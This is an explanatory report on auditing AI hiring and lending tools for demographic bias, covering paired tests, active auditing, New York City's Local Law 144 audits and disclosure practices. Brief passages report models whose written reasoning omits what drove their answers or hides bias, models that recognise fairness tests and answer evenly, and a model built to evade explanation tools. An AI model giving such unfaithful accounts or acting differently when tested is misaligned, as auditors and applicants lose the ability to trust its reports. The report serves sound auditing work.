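A paired test removes those differences by submitting the same application twice with one detail changed. Economists developed it to study human employers, sending out fictitious CVs under names that suggested different races. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapts one of the largest of these experiments to language models.

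Researchers took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the US and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the candidate a phone interview. They set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so that random variation would not look like bias.

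Only pairs with different answers reveal anything about bias. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, split 1,396 pairs. It favoured the White name in 953 of them and the Black name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether such a split could be chance:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

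Pairing also needs far less data, because everything the two applications share cancels out. If a model gives the two applications different decisions in 5.8% of pairs, as GPT-3.5-turbo did, an auditor needs about 1.96² × 0.058 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 560 pairs to estimate the gap to within 0.02, compared with 4,800 people per group for logged outcomes. The auditor also doesn't need applicants' personal data, since the people are invented.

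Auditors need to choose the names in test pairs carefully. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, forty for each of eight combinations of race and gender, so that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual names. A name can still signal more than the auditor intends. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems that make decisions, warns that Hispanic names do not isolate race, because they may also suggest that a person was born abroad.

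A name test would also miss the flaw in the CV tool, because both versions of an application would contain the same career gap. The auditor has to think of changing the gap. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a more general method in which a language model rewrites an application with the smallest edits that make a chosen concept clearly present or absent. With "career break" as the concept, this would expose the penalty for career gaps, and the employer's own records could then show whether it falls mainly on women.

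Auditors should test the finished product wherever possible. An auditor who sends CVs straight to the rented language model does not test the software firm's instructions, ranking code and thresholds, any of which could create or remove a gap. The published studies below have this limitation because they test models with the researchers' own instructions.

### What tests of language models have found

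Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.12 points, more than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found among 108 large US employers. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no clear gap or a preference for Black names, of up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

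A tool can treat people differently because of their names and still pass the usual test, the four-fifths rule. Gaps of this size often pass, because a difference of 2.12 points pushes the impact ratio below 0.8 only if the higher callback rate is under about 11%.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that five models gave higher salary estimates, on average, when a CV was presented as a man's. The researchers made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked each model to estimate a salary. The average estimate for the male versions was 0.98% to 2.82% higher, depending on the model. One of the five models was GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024.

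Part of that gap comes from wording. The male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions adjectives such as "empathetic", imitating common descriptions of men and women. In a follow-up with 300 CVs, the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it was roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap. An employer whose applicants describe themselves in less stereotyped terms might see a smaller gap.

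More recent models may respond less to names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 of a place in the ranking, about twice the largest demographic effect on the same outcome, although the difference between the two effects was within the margin of error.

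A finding of no bias is informative only if the test could have detected bias. Vohra and Ravikiran checked their test by planting artificial disparities in the triage rankings. It measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller one included zero. Their results are therefore good evidence against large effects of names in these models, and much weaker evidence against small ones. They also used only twelve base profiles in each field. More audits should include planted disparities, because without them a reader can't tell whether the model is fair or the test is too insensitive to detect bias.

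They also found that in the most obvious side-by-side test, where the four candidates differed only in their names, the models ranked them equal every time. The same happened when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. These ties don't show how a model ranks real applicants, who are never identical. The researchers got usable rankings only by varying the candidates' qualifications and balancing them across groups.

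The largest gaps come from lending. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real US mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They submitted each application to each model twice, once with its own neighbourhood's details and once with those of a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level, and kept the borrower's finances the same. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York with their original details, and 34.0% with the details of a mostly White neighbourhood.

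Another model, Mistral-7B, denied both versions at almost the same rate, but for different reasons. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it cited the catch-all reason "Other" for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of their counterparts. An audit of approval rates alone would have missed this disadvantage, since an applicant can do little with "Other".

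These numbers probably overstate what a working lender would see. The prompts stated the neighbourhood's minority share outright and left out credit scores, which may have pushed the models to rely on the neighbourhood. Real lenders had denied all the applications, and the models were much smaller than the leading systems of 2026. The study gives stronger evidence that quick fixes are unreliable. An instruction to ignore the neighbourhood cut Llama-3.1-8B's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling the model to act as a fair-lending examiner raised it to 14.1.

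In the hiring study by Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had the strongest preference for Black names of all fourteen models, even though it penalised minority neighbourhoods in another test. These results do not contradict each other, because the tests used different tasks and different signals.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) examined how the signal used to indicate a user's race affects a model's answers. The researchers sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, and indicated race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. Different signals of the same race changed the answers in only partly similar ways, with an average correlation of about 0.66, while the same kind of signal for Black and White users produced nearly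 identical changes, with a correlation of about 0.98. In some cases, the choice of signal reversed which group appeared to do better.

Auditors cannot rely on general findings about language models to determine whether a particular CV tool favours men or women. They need to test the tool on its own task with several demographic signals, because a tool that shows no bias on names may still be biased on dialect or neighbourhood.

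### Choosing the most informative queries

Outside auditors often have to pay for each query or work within a limit set by the vendor. Active auditing needs fewer queries because it uses the model's earlier answers to choose the next case. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called BAFA, which starts from a pool of texts whose correct labels and groups the auditor already knows.

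After a few initial queries, the auditor trains two small stand-in models. Both must match the answers received so far to within a tolerance, but one is trained to maximize the gap between groups and the other to minimize it. The true gap should lie between the two. The auditor then queries the deployed model on the cases where the stand-ins' outputs differ most, retrains the stand-ins, and repeats until the range is narrow enough.

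Hartmann and colleagues tried this on a hate-speech detector that they had deliberately biased. BAFA needed 144 queries to bring the average error below 0.02, while random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956, about 41 times as many. On GPT-4.1-mini, which predicted people's occupations from short biographies, BAFA needed 340 queries and random sampling needed 1,748, about five times as many. With a looser target of 0.05, BAFA needed 148 and random sampling needed 212.

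The fivefold figure is a better guide to real audits, because nobody had planted a severe bias in GPT-4.1-mini. BAFA compares how well the model ranks correct cases above incorrect ones in each group, rather than comparing selection rates, so the auditor needs true labels, which are rarely available in hiring. Retraining the stand-ins also takes a lot of computing, which could cancel out the saving for a small organisation.

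In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) audit models for statistical parity with a method that can handle more than two groups. The auditor submits one person from each group at a time and learns only how the model's decisions differ, which makes the model harder to copy. After 1,000 queries, the method usually had a smaller error than the alternatives they tested, but they give no overall figure for queries saved.

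An auditor can also save queries by sampling at random and stopping early, although a gap close to the allowed limit can still take most of the query budget. Pitsiorlas and colleagues allowed a gap of up to 5 points between groups. After each answer, they compared how well the data fitted a gap above that limit with how well they fitted one below it, and they stopped when the evidence was strong enough either way. For a model with a 17-point gap in selection rates, the audit took 191 queries on average instead of the full budget of 4,000. For a model with a 9-point gap, it took about 2,350, and a quarter of the audits ended without a verdict. In one test of equal opportunity, where the gap was 7.5 points, 80% of the audits ended without a verdict.

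Some auditors only want to prove that a failure exists. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets them pick suspicious cases freely and stop whenever they like. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the system on each case. If the system meets its performance target in every sizeable group, the bets have no expected profit, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A stake of 20 is therefore sound evidence of a failure, and auditors sometimes reach it after as few as 20 cases. Because the auditor chose suspicious cases, the results can't be used to estimate how common the failure is or to calculate an impact ratio.

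### When group membership is unknown

Paired tests and their variants avoid personal data, but an auditor analyzing real outcomes needs to know who belongs to which group. The most direct way to find out is to ask. Employers can put voluntary questions on a separate form and keep the answers from recruiters and the CV tool. But people who expect discrimination may be the least willing to answer. If many applicants leave the form blank, the auditor should at least calculate how the ratio would change under the best and worst assumptions about them.

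US employers may lose one official reason to keep such records. Larger private employers must file annual EEO-1 reports on the race and sex of their staff, but in July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending that requirement along with five related reports. The reports cover employees, not applicants, so they were never enough to audit a hiring tool. However, an employer that stops collecting this data on employees may be less likely to collect it on applicants.

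Auditors can also infer group membership. First names are a rough guide to gender. For race, a widely used US method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding combines surnames with addresses. Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are White, and the applicant's district is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans. The odds that the applicant is Black are then 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The method is less accurate for people who took a spouse's surname or live in mixed areas, and it can't be used to infer disability.

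Errors in these guesses tend to hide bias. The tool described earlier selects 50% of one group and 38% of another, a ratio of 0.76. If 15% of the people under each label really belong to the other group, and the mistakes are unrelated to selection, the apparent rates become 48.2% and 39.8%. The ratio rises to 0.83, and the tool passes the four-fifths rule. An audit based on inferred groups should therefore report how accurate the inference is, and readers should put little trust in a narrow pass.

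A trusted third party, such as a statistics office or a university, can hold the sensitive data instead of the employer. The employer sends it a list of coded applicant numbers and outcomes. The third party matches these with the groups that applicants reported and returns only the totals, leaving out groups so small that a total could identify someone. This keeps an applicant's ethnicity from the employer, but applicants have to trust another organisation. In the EU, Article 4a's ban on access by other parties may also prevent this arrangement.

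### Drift after launch

A tool that passes at launch can become biased later, even if the employer changes nothing. The model provider may replace the language model, the software firm may edit its instructions, or a new advertising campaign may bring in different applicants. Across three OpenAI models, Gao and colleagues measured a preference for White names of 2.12 points, then a preference for Black names of 0.61 points, then no clear gap. A software firm that switched from the first model to the second would have reversed its tool's bias without meaning to. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, since an audit of statistical parity may no longer apply once the model's owner has replaced it.

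Such a change takes a long time to show up in logged outcomes. An employer with 100 female applicants a month would take four years to reach the 4,800 needed for a margin of 0.02, and the tool would probably have changed several times by then. With a stored set of several hundred paired applications, the employer can check a new version in a day. It makes sense to rerun the pairs at every update and to use the logs to find changes in the applicant pool and problems that the pairs don't cover.

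Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If an employer tests a fair tool every month at the 5% level, and the monthly results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 46%. The employer can require stronger evidence each month, or use a betting method like that of Zhou and colleagues, which limits the chance of any false alarm across all the checks to 5%. The employer also needs the vendor to tell it when the model has changed, so that it can rerun the pairs at the right time.

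## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory?

New York City has required employers to test hiring software for bias since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial systems. Few employers have published an audit, and many published audits are too incomplete to show whether a tool is biased.

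### What the law demands

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

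The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to calculate impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The rule takes its categories from the federal EEO-1 report, which the EEOC has proposed to abolish, so the city may soon need to define its own categories.

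The median is a poor test of the CV tool. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the recruiter sees only the top thirty names and 24 are men, women reach the recruiter at a quarter of the men's rate. An auditor who treats the software as a scoring tool does not have to calculate that figure.

The law sets no pass mark for audits. One of the rule's examples is an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", with an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Under this law, an employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no particular action whatever an audit finds, although other laws still ban discrimination. The required calculations don't cover age or disability. Employers must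 tell candidates how to request an alternative to the tool, but they don't have to offer one.

### Employers decide whether they are covered

The law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the department's rule, this means that the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other single factor
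- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached another way

Two employers could buy the same CV tool and have different duties under the law. If recruiters see only the thirty highest-scoring applicants, the score alone has eliminated everyone else, and the law should apply. If another employer lets recruiters open every application and describes the score as one factor among several, it can argue that it is exempt, even if its recruiters never look past the thirtieth name. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided.

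Wright and colleagues studied the early results in October and November 2023. They had 155 students search for audits and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to thirty minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, most of which recruit Cornell University graduates, the team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The lack of a public report from some 95% of these employers doesn't prove that they broke the law. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might consider itself exempt, or might have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Of the 26 firms that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

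Fear of lawsuits can discourage employers from publishing bad results as well as from testing. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners working under the law, and several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, though they could not establish why. The published results are therefore probably better than they would be across all the tools in use.

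### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) carried out the fullest study of the audits themselves, *Auditing the Audits*. They searched for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, which took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, each for a particular tool and position.

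The audit reports covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. But some of that software only stores and sorts applications, and some of the companies may not hire in New York, so nobody knows how many audits are missing.

Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. This does not mean that 53% of the tools were biased, because a full audit contains 23 ratios and is counted here if even one is low. Small samples make low ratios more likely, because the rule compares every group with the group that has the highest rate. In the city's "culture fit" example, one of the two groups tied for the highest rate has only four people. A high rate that arises by chance in such a small group lowers the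 ratio of every other group.

No comparison of all men with all women produced a ratio below 0.8. Some sets of results by race, or by race and sex combined, did include such a ratio. In 41% of those sets, a non-White group did much worse than a White one. The rest showed no clear pattern.

Some of the audits contained no information about real applicants. The rule lets auditors use "test data" when there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, and the department set no requirements for how to produce test data. About 16% of the reports relied on it. In some, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results had no evident connection to the hiring tool. In another case, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

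Real data can mislead too, because the rule allows auditors to pool results from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The rule sets no minimum contribution and doesn't require the employers to be hiring for similar jobs.

Pooling data from several employers can hide a poor result at one of them. Suppose an employer's CV tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.60. Other employers using the same tool select 950 of 1,900 men and 930 of 1,900 women. Together they select 50% of men and 48% of women, so the pooled ratio is 0.96. The first employer can post that figure on its website without revealing its own ratio.

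Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. They thought the reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue likely included results from the same analyses. The rule permits this, but an applicant to JetBlue who reads the company's audit may be learning mostly about other companies.

### How missing data changes a verdict

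In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In several audits, this information was missing for more than half of the applicants. The city prohibits auditors from inferring race or sex, so they cannot use surnames or addresses to estimate the missing data. Each audit must include the number of people left out, but its ratios cover only the rest.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could move each ratio. If *x* applicants did not state their group, the extreme cases are that all of them belong to the group in question and the tool either rejected or selected every one:

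selected ÷ (applied + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) ÷ (applied + *x*)

Suppose the tool selected 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the most successful group has a selection rate of 0.5. The published impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.90, a comfortable pass. Now add 50 applicants whose group is unknown:

- lowest: 45 ÷ 150 = 0.30, and 0.30 ÷ 0.5 = 0.60
- highest: 95 ÷ 150 ≈ 0.63, and 0.63 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 1.27

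The group's true ratio could be anywhere from a clear failure to a large advantage. At the top of the range, its rate would be 0.63, above the 0.5 of the group that previously had the highest rate. That other group's ratio would then be 0.5 ÷ 0.63, or about 0.79, so the tool would fail the four-fifths rule at both ends of the range.

Among audits that disclosed how many applicants' groups were unknown, 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8 if all those applicants belonged to one group, which is unlikely. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Neither figure estimates how many ratios are actually below 0.8. The second assumption may be too generous, since some groups may leave the demographic question blank more often than others.

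The range would be considerably narrower if the audit reported how many of the 50 unidentified applicants the tool selected. The employer knows this number, but the law doesn't require the audit to include it. If it was 20, the worst case for the group is that it contains the 30 who were rejected and none of the 20 who were selected, which gives a selection rate of 45 ÷ 130 and a ratio of 0.69. The best case is the reverse, which gives 65 ÷ 120 and a ratio of 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report results for people of unknown group, which would cost employers almost nothing.

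### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the system "ineffective". The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential breaches in the same audits.

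These were potential breaches, and one company could account for several. But the choice of companies is at least as worrying as the count. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that the 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published audits. The department was therefore checking employers that had at least tried to comply, and the lists would have left out any company that ignored the law entirely. The Office of the New York State Comptroller's *Addressing Housing Discrimination Complaints* (2025), a newsletter that also covers the hiring audit, says the department had particular trouble identifying breaches by employers that did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

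For other breaches the department relied mainly on complaints, which rarely reached it. DLA Piper reports that the city's 311 helpline misdirected 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools. It told one caller to complain to the employer. Even a working helpline would have missed many cases, because the department, in its guidance, asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know.

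The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells these audits and produced some of those that Gerchick and colleagues criticised. The department promised to track complaints properly, monitor the yearly audit deadline and consult the city's technology office. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding unreported breaches, or to fully investigate the potential breaches the Comptroller had identified.

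That reply is unconvincing. The department waits for complaints and doesn't want to know why so few arrive, so it has little basis for saying that most employers comply.

The department's approach may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, describes a more aggressive department under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official who became commissioner early in the year. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division. But its new priorities also include pricing and subscriptions, so Local Law 144 may not get much of the extra capacity. The law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a report on how such tools affect employees.

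### What a weak law still taught

Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Wright and colleagues add that nobody can tell whether it has reduced discrimination. An incomplete audit may do harm if it reassures people. One vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening features were free of bias, although the published version of the audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group.

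The best argument for the law is that it exposed these problems while the stakes were fairly low. Before 2023, lawmakers could assume that employers would know which groups their applicants belonged to, or that "test data" would resemble real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues checked such assumptions against 116 audits and released their data and code. A legislature drafting a similar law can now require auditors to test the score threshold an employer actually uses, and to keep old audits online.

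The most useful of their ten recommendations is that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool. A register would make audits easy to find, but an employer that considered itself exempt could still stay off it. The city could close that gap by requiring employers that use hiring software but claim exemption to file a signed statement explaining why the law does not cover them. Inspectors could then check these claims instead of depending on applicants to report tools they have never heard of.

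## What must be disclosed, to whom, and what does disclosure prove?

Disclosures about a CV-screening tool have at least five audiences: the applicant, the employer, the software firm that builds on another company's model, the regulator and the public. A document written for one of them rarely helps the others much. For example, an employer that complies with New York's Local Law 144 posts impact ratios, which a researcher can use but which don't explain to a rejected applicant why the employer turned her down.

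A document can prove that a firm made certain claims on a certain date, but not that its tool is fair or accurate. Those claims are useful if somebody else can test them. An auditor can test "the tool rejected 18% of qualified women and 11% of qualified men", unlike "our AI is designed to be fair", and a firm that publishes such a figure takes a risk if it is false.

### What a rejected applicant needs to know

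"We may use automated technologies to support our recruitment" would be a poor notice for the CV tool. The applicant couldn't tell from it whether software scored her, or whether the score mattered. A good notice, sent before she applies, would give her:

- the tool's name, version and maker
- its role, for example "software ranks every application for this job, and recruiters normally read the top thirty"
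- the data it uses, such as the CV and the application form, and any obvious source it ignores, such as social media
- the qualities that raise or lower a score
- a contact and a deadline for requesting an alternative, a correction or a human review

If the employer rejects her, a second document should state what part the tool played in the decision, the main reasons for her rejection, and the facts about her behind those reasons. She can check only the facts herself. She will notice, for example, if the software read "2019–2023" as a single year.

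An outsider can check the first notice with paired tests. If the notice states that career gaps are not a factor, but applications with a gap consistently score lower than otherwise identical applications without one, the notice is wrong. Checking the claim about the top thirty requires the employer's records of which applications recruiters opened.

### Where the reasons come from

Software firms have three main ways to produce reasons for a single decision. A feature attribution divides the score among the parts of the application. Suppose a job has a pass mark of 65, and an applicant with a career gap and no professional certificate scores 52. The software firm reruns the tool on edited copies of her application:

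| Version of the application | Score |
|---|---|
| No gap, has certificate | 70 |
| Gap, has certificate | 60 |
| No gap, no certificate | 66 |
| Gap, no certificate (the real one) | 52 |

The gap lowers her score by 10 points if she has the certificate and by 14 if she doesn't. Shapley values, a common method borrowed from game theory, average the two and attribute 12 points to the gap. The same calculation attributes 6 points, the average of 4 and 8, to the missing certificate. Together, the two account for the full 18-point shortfall. Because 20 features have more than a million combinations, in practice the software tests only a sample.

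A counterfactual is a change to the application that would have changed the result. The applicant would have passed with a score of 66 if she had no career gap, but adding the certificate would have left her at 60, which is still a fail. The attribution lists the missing certificate as a reason, so she might spend a year earning one and still fall short. The counterfactual would help her avoid that mistake, though she can't undo a career gap. Removing only the gap from a CV is also hard, because filling it with a job adds experience too.

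The third way is to ask the language model to explain the score. This is easy and produces fluent text, but the explanation is not guaranteed to match what produced the score.

Research from 2025 gives good grounds for distrusting models' written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

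Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested a case much closer to the CV tool. When they added realistic details to a hiring task, such as a company description and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% by race or gender, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models could infer race from clues as slight as a college's name. Their written reasoning gave no sign of the bias, so an employer that audited the stated reasons would not have found it.

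Models are also poor at producing their own counterfactuals. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change. The edits usually worked but were far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible edit, the models usually changed too little to alter the prediction. A rejected job applicant who asked such a model what would have got her an interview could easily get advice that fails.

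Feature attributions have a different weakness, which is that they depend on how a model treats artificial inputs created by the attribution software. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) by building a model that used race in decisions about real people but not on the artificial inputs. The software then listed irrelevant features as the main reasons for the decisions. Few vendors are likely to cheat this deliberately, but even without cheating, attributions rely on edited versions of applications, some of which are unlike anything a real person would send.

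The language models in these studies are well behind those of December 2026, and newer ones may explain their decisions more accurately. An employer can test this. If the stated reason is "too little experience of data analysis", the employer can add that experience to a copy of the application and resubmit it. If the score barely changes, the reason was probably wrong. After a few hundred such tests, the employer could report how often the stated reasons affected the score. Applicants should give little weight to reasons from a vendor that has never run such a test.

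### What the employer, the software firm and the regulator need

The employer needs instructions that it can compare with its own experience. Good ones for the CV tool might contain these entries:

| Field | Example of a good entry | How the employer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Ranks English-language applications for office jobs; untested on manual jobs | Compare with the jobs it advertises |
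| Error rates | Rejected 72 of 400 qualified women (18%) and 66 of 600 qualified men (11%) | Have recruiters rate a random sample of applications without seeing the scores |
| Known limits | Often misreads two-column CVs and foreign qualifications | Submit some |
| Meaning of the score | Rank among applicants for the same job, not the chance of being suitable | Submit one CV to a strong and a weak pool of applicants |
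| Changes | Date and version of every change to the language model, with advance notice | Rerun a stored set of paired applications |

A vendor could truthfully report the same test as a single error rate of 13.8%, but that would hide the difference between women and men, which is 7 points with a margin of about 4.5. The instructions should also explain who decided which applicants were qualified, because that judgement may itself be biased.

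The software firm needs technical documentation from the model provider. The useful fields are the model's exact version, the earlier models it derives from, its training data, test results with the prompts that produced them, permitted uses, and the date the provider will withdraw the version. The firm also needs to know about any quantization (storing a model's weights less precisely so that it needs less memory and computing power), because this can change the model's answers. The firm can repeat the tests itself but cannot check most of what the provider tells it about training data.

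The regulator needs the records behind all these documents: design decisions, test plans written before the tests, every result including the bad ones, complaints, and logs that tie each score to a version of the tool. It can also make a stronger check than anyone else by picking twenty rejected applicants from the employer's records and ordering the software firm to reproduce their scores. If the firm can't, either its file is unreliable or it built its tool on a model that no longer exists. The second problem may become common, since model providers regularly retire old versions.

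### What model companies tell the public

Members of the public mostly depend on model cards and system cards. A model card describes a model's purpose, how it was built, its test results and its limits. A system card also covers the safeguards and software around the model. A good card for the CV tool would list the languages and jobs it suits, the results and number of people tested for each group, known failures and the date of the last test. An outsider could repeat the test if they had its code and prompts.

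Few model companies meet that standard. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of a survey that began in 2023, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 the model and its release; and 36 its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object or clarify, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

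The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, so it seems odd that one company refused to take part because, it told the researchers, this kind of transparency was inappropriate for firms that serve businesses.

Companies disclose least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages, earning 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% for information on how people use their models, 26% for computing power and its environmental effects, and 29% for the models' impact. They scored much higher on acceptable-use policies, at 69%. A software firm can easily find out whether a provider allows its models to be used in hiring tools, but will struggle to learn which CVs, if any, were in the training data.

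Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three others scored zero for disclosing basic information about the model itself, such as its size and design, though many of them publish a model card or technical report. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only two supplied the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so high test results could partly reflect memorization. Only four companies published risk evaluations when they released their models.

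The average was 58 in 2024, but the two averages are not comparable because most of the indicators have changed since then. Of the current indicators, 55 are new and only nine stayed the same. Some companies did withdraw information, however. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 and no longer does. The index also credits a company for explaining that it lacks some information and naming the firm that has it. A model provider that trains on rented servers could earn the point for energy use by explaining that it lacks the figure and naming its cloud company. This rule is reasonable for a chain of suppliers, but it means that even IBM's score measures openness and not the quality of the facts disclosed, let alone the safety of the model.

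### New York City's register

A public register lists the algorithmic tools that government bodies use. New York's Local Law 35 of 2021, separate from the hiring law, requires city agencies to report the ones they use every year. NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools for 2025, up from 55 the year before. Nineteen agencies reported them, and another 39 reported none.

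The entries are more informative than most corporate notices. The city's child-protection agency, for example, uses a model to pick about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year for extra review. Its entry describes what the model predicts, the records it draws on, how often staff use it and who sees the scores. The agency tested the model on 205,241 past records, but the entry omits the results, so parents can't learn from it how often the model is wrong or whether it makes more mistakes about some groups of families.

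The zeros are as hard to interpret as the missing hiring audits. An agency has to report a tool only if it analyses data, helps to make decisions and materially affects the public, and agencies could read these criteria narrowly. At a council hearing in October 2024, summarised in citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024), the city's technology office said that agencies certify their own reports and that the office had no way to verify all of them.

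The State Comptroller returned to this problem in an August 2026 follow-up to a 2023 audit. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, and some risk assessments were done only on a "consultative or voluntary basis". Smart Cities Dive reports that the technology office had partially carried out all three of the 2023 recommendations but had not finished its work on monitoring accuracy and bias. The office pointed to the record number of tools in the register. That number could reflect better reporting, wider use of AI or both, and no one can tell which without a complete inventory.

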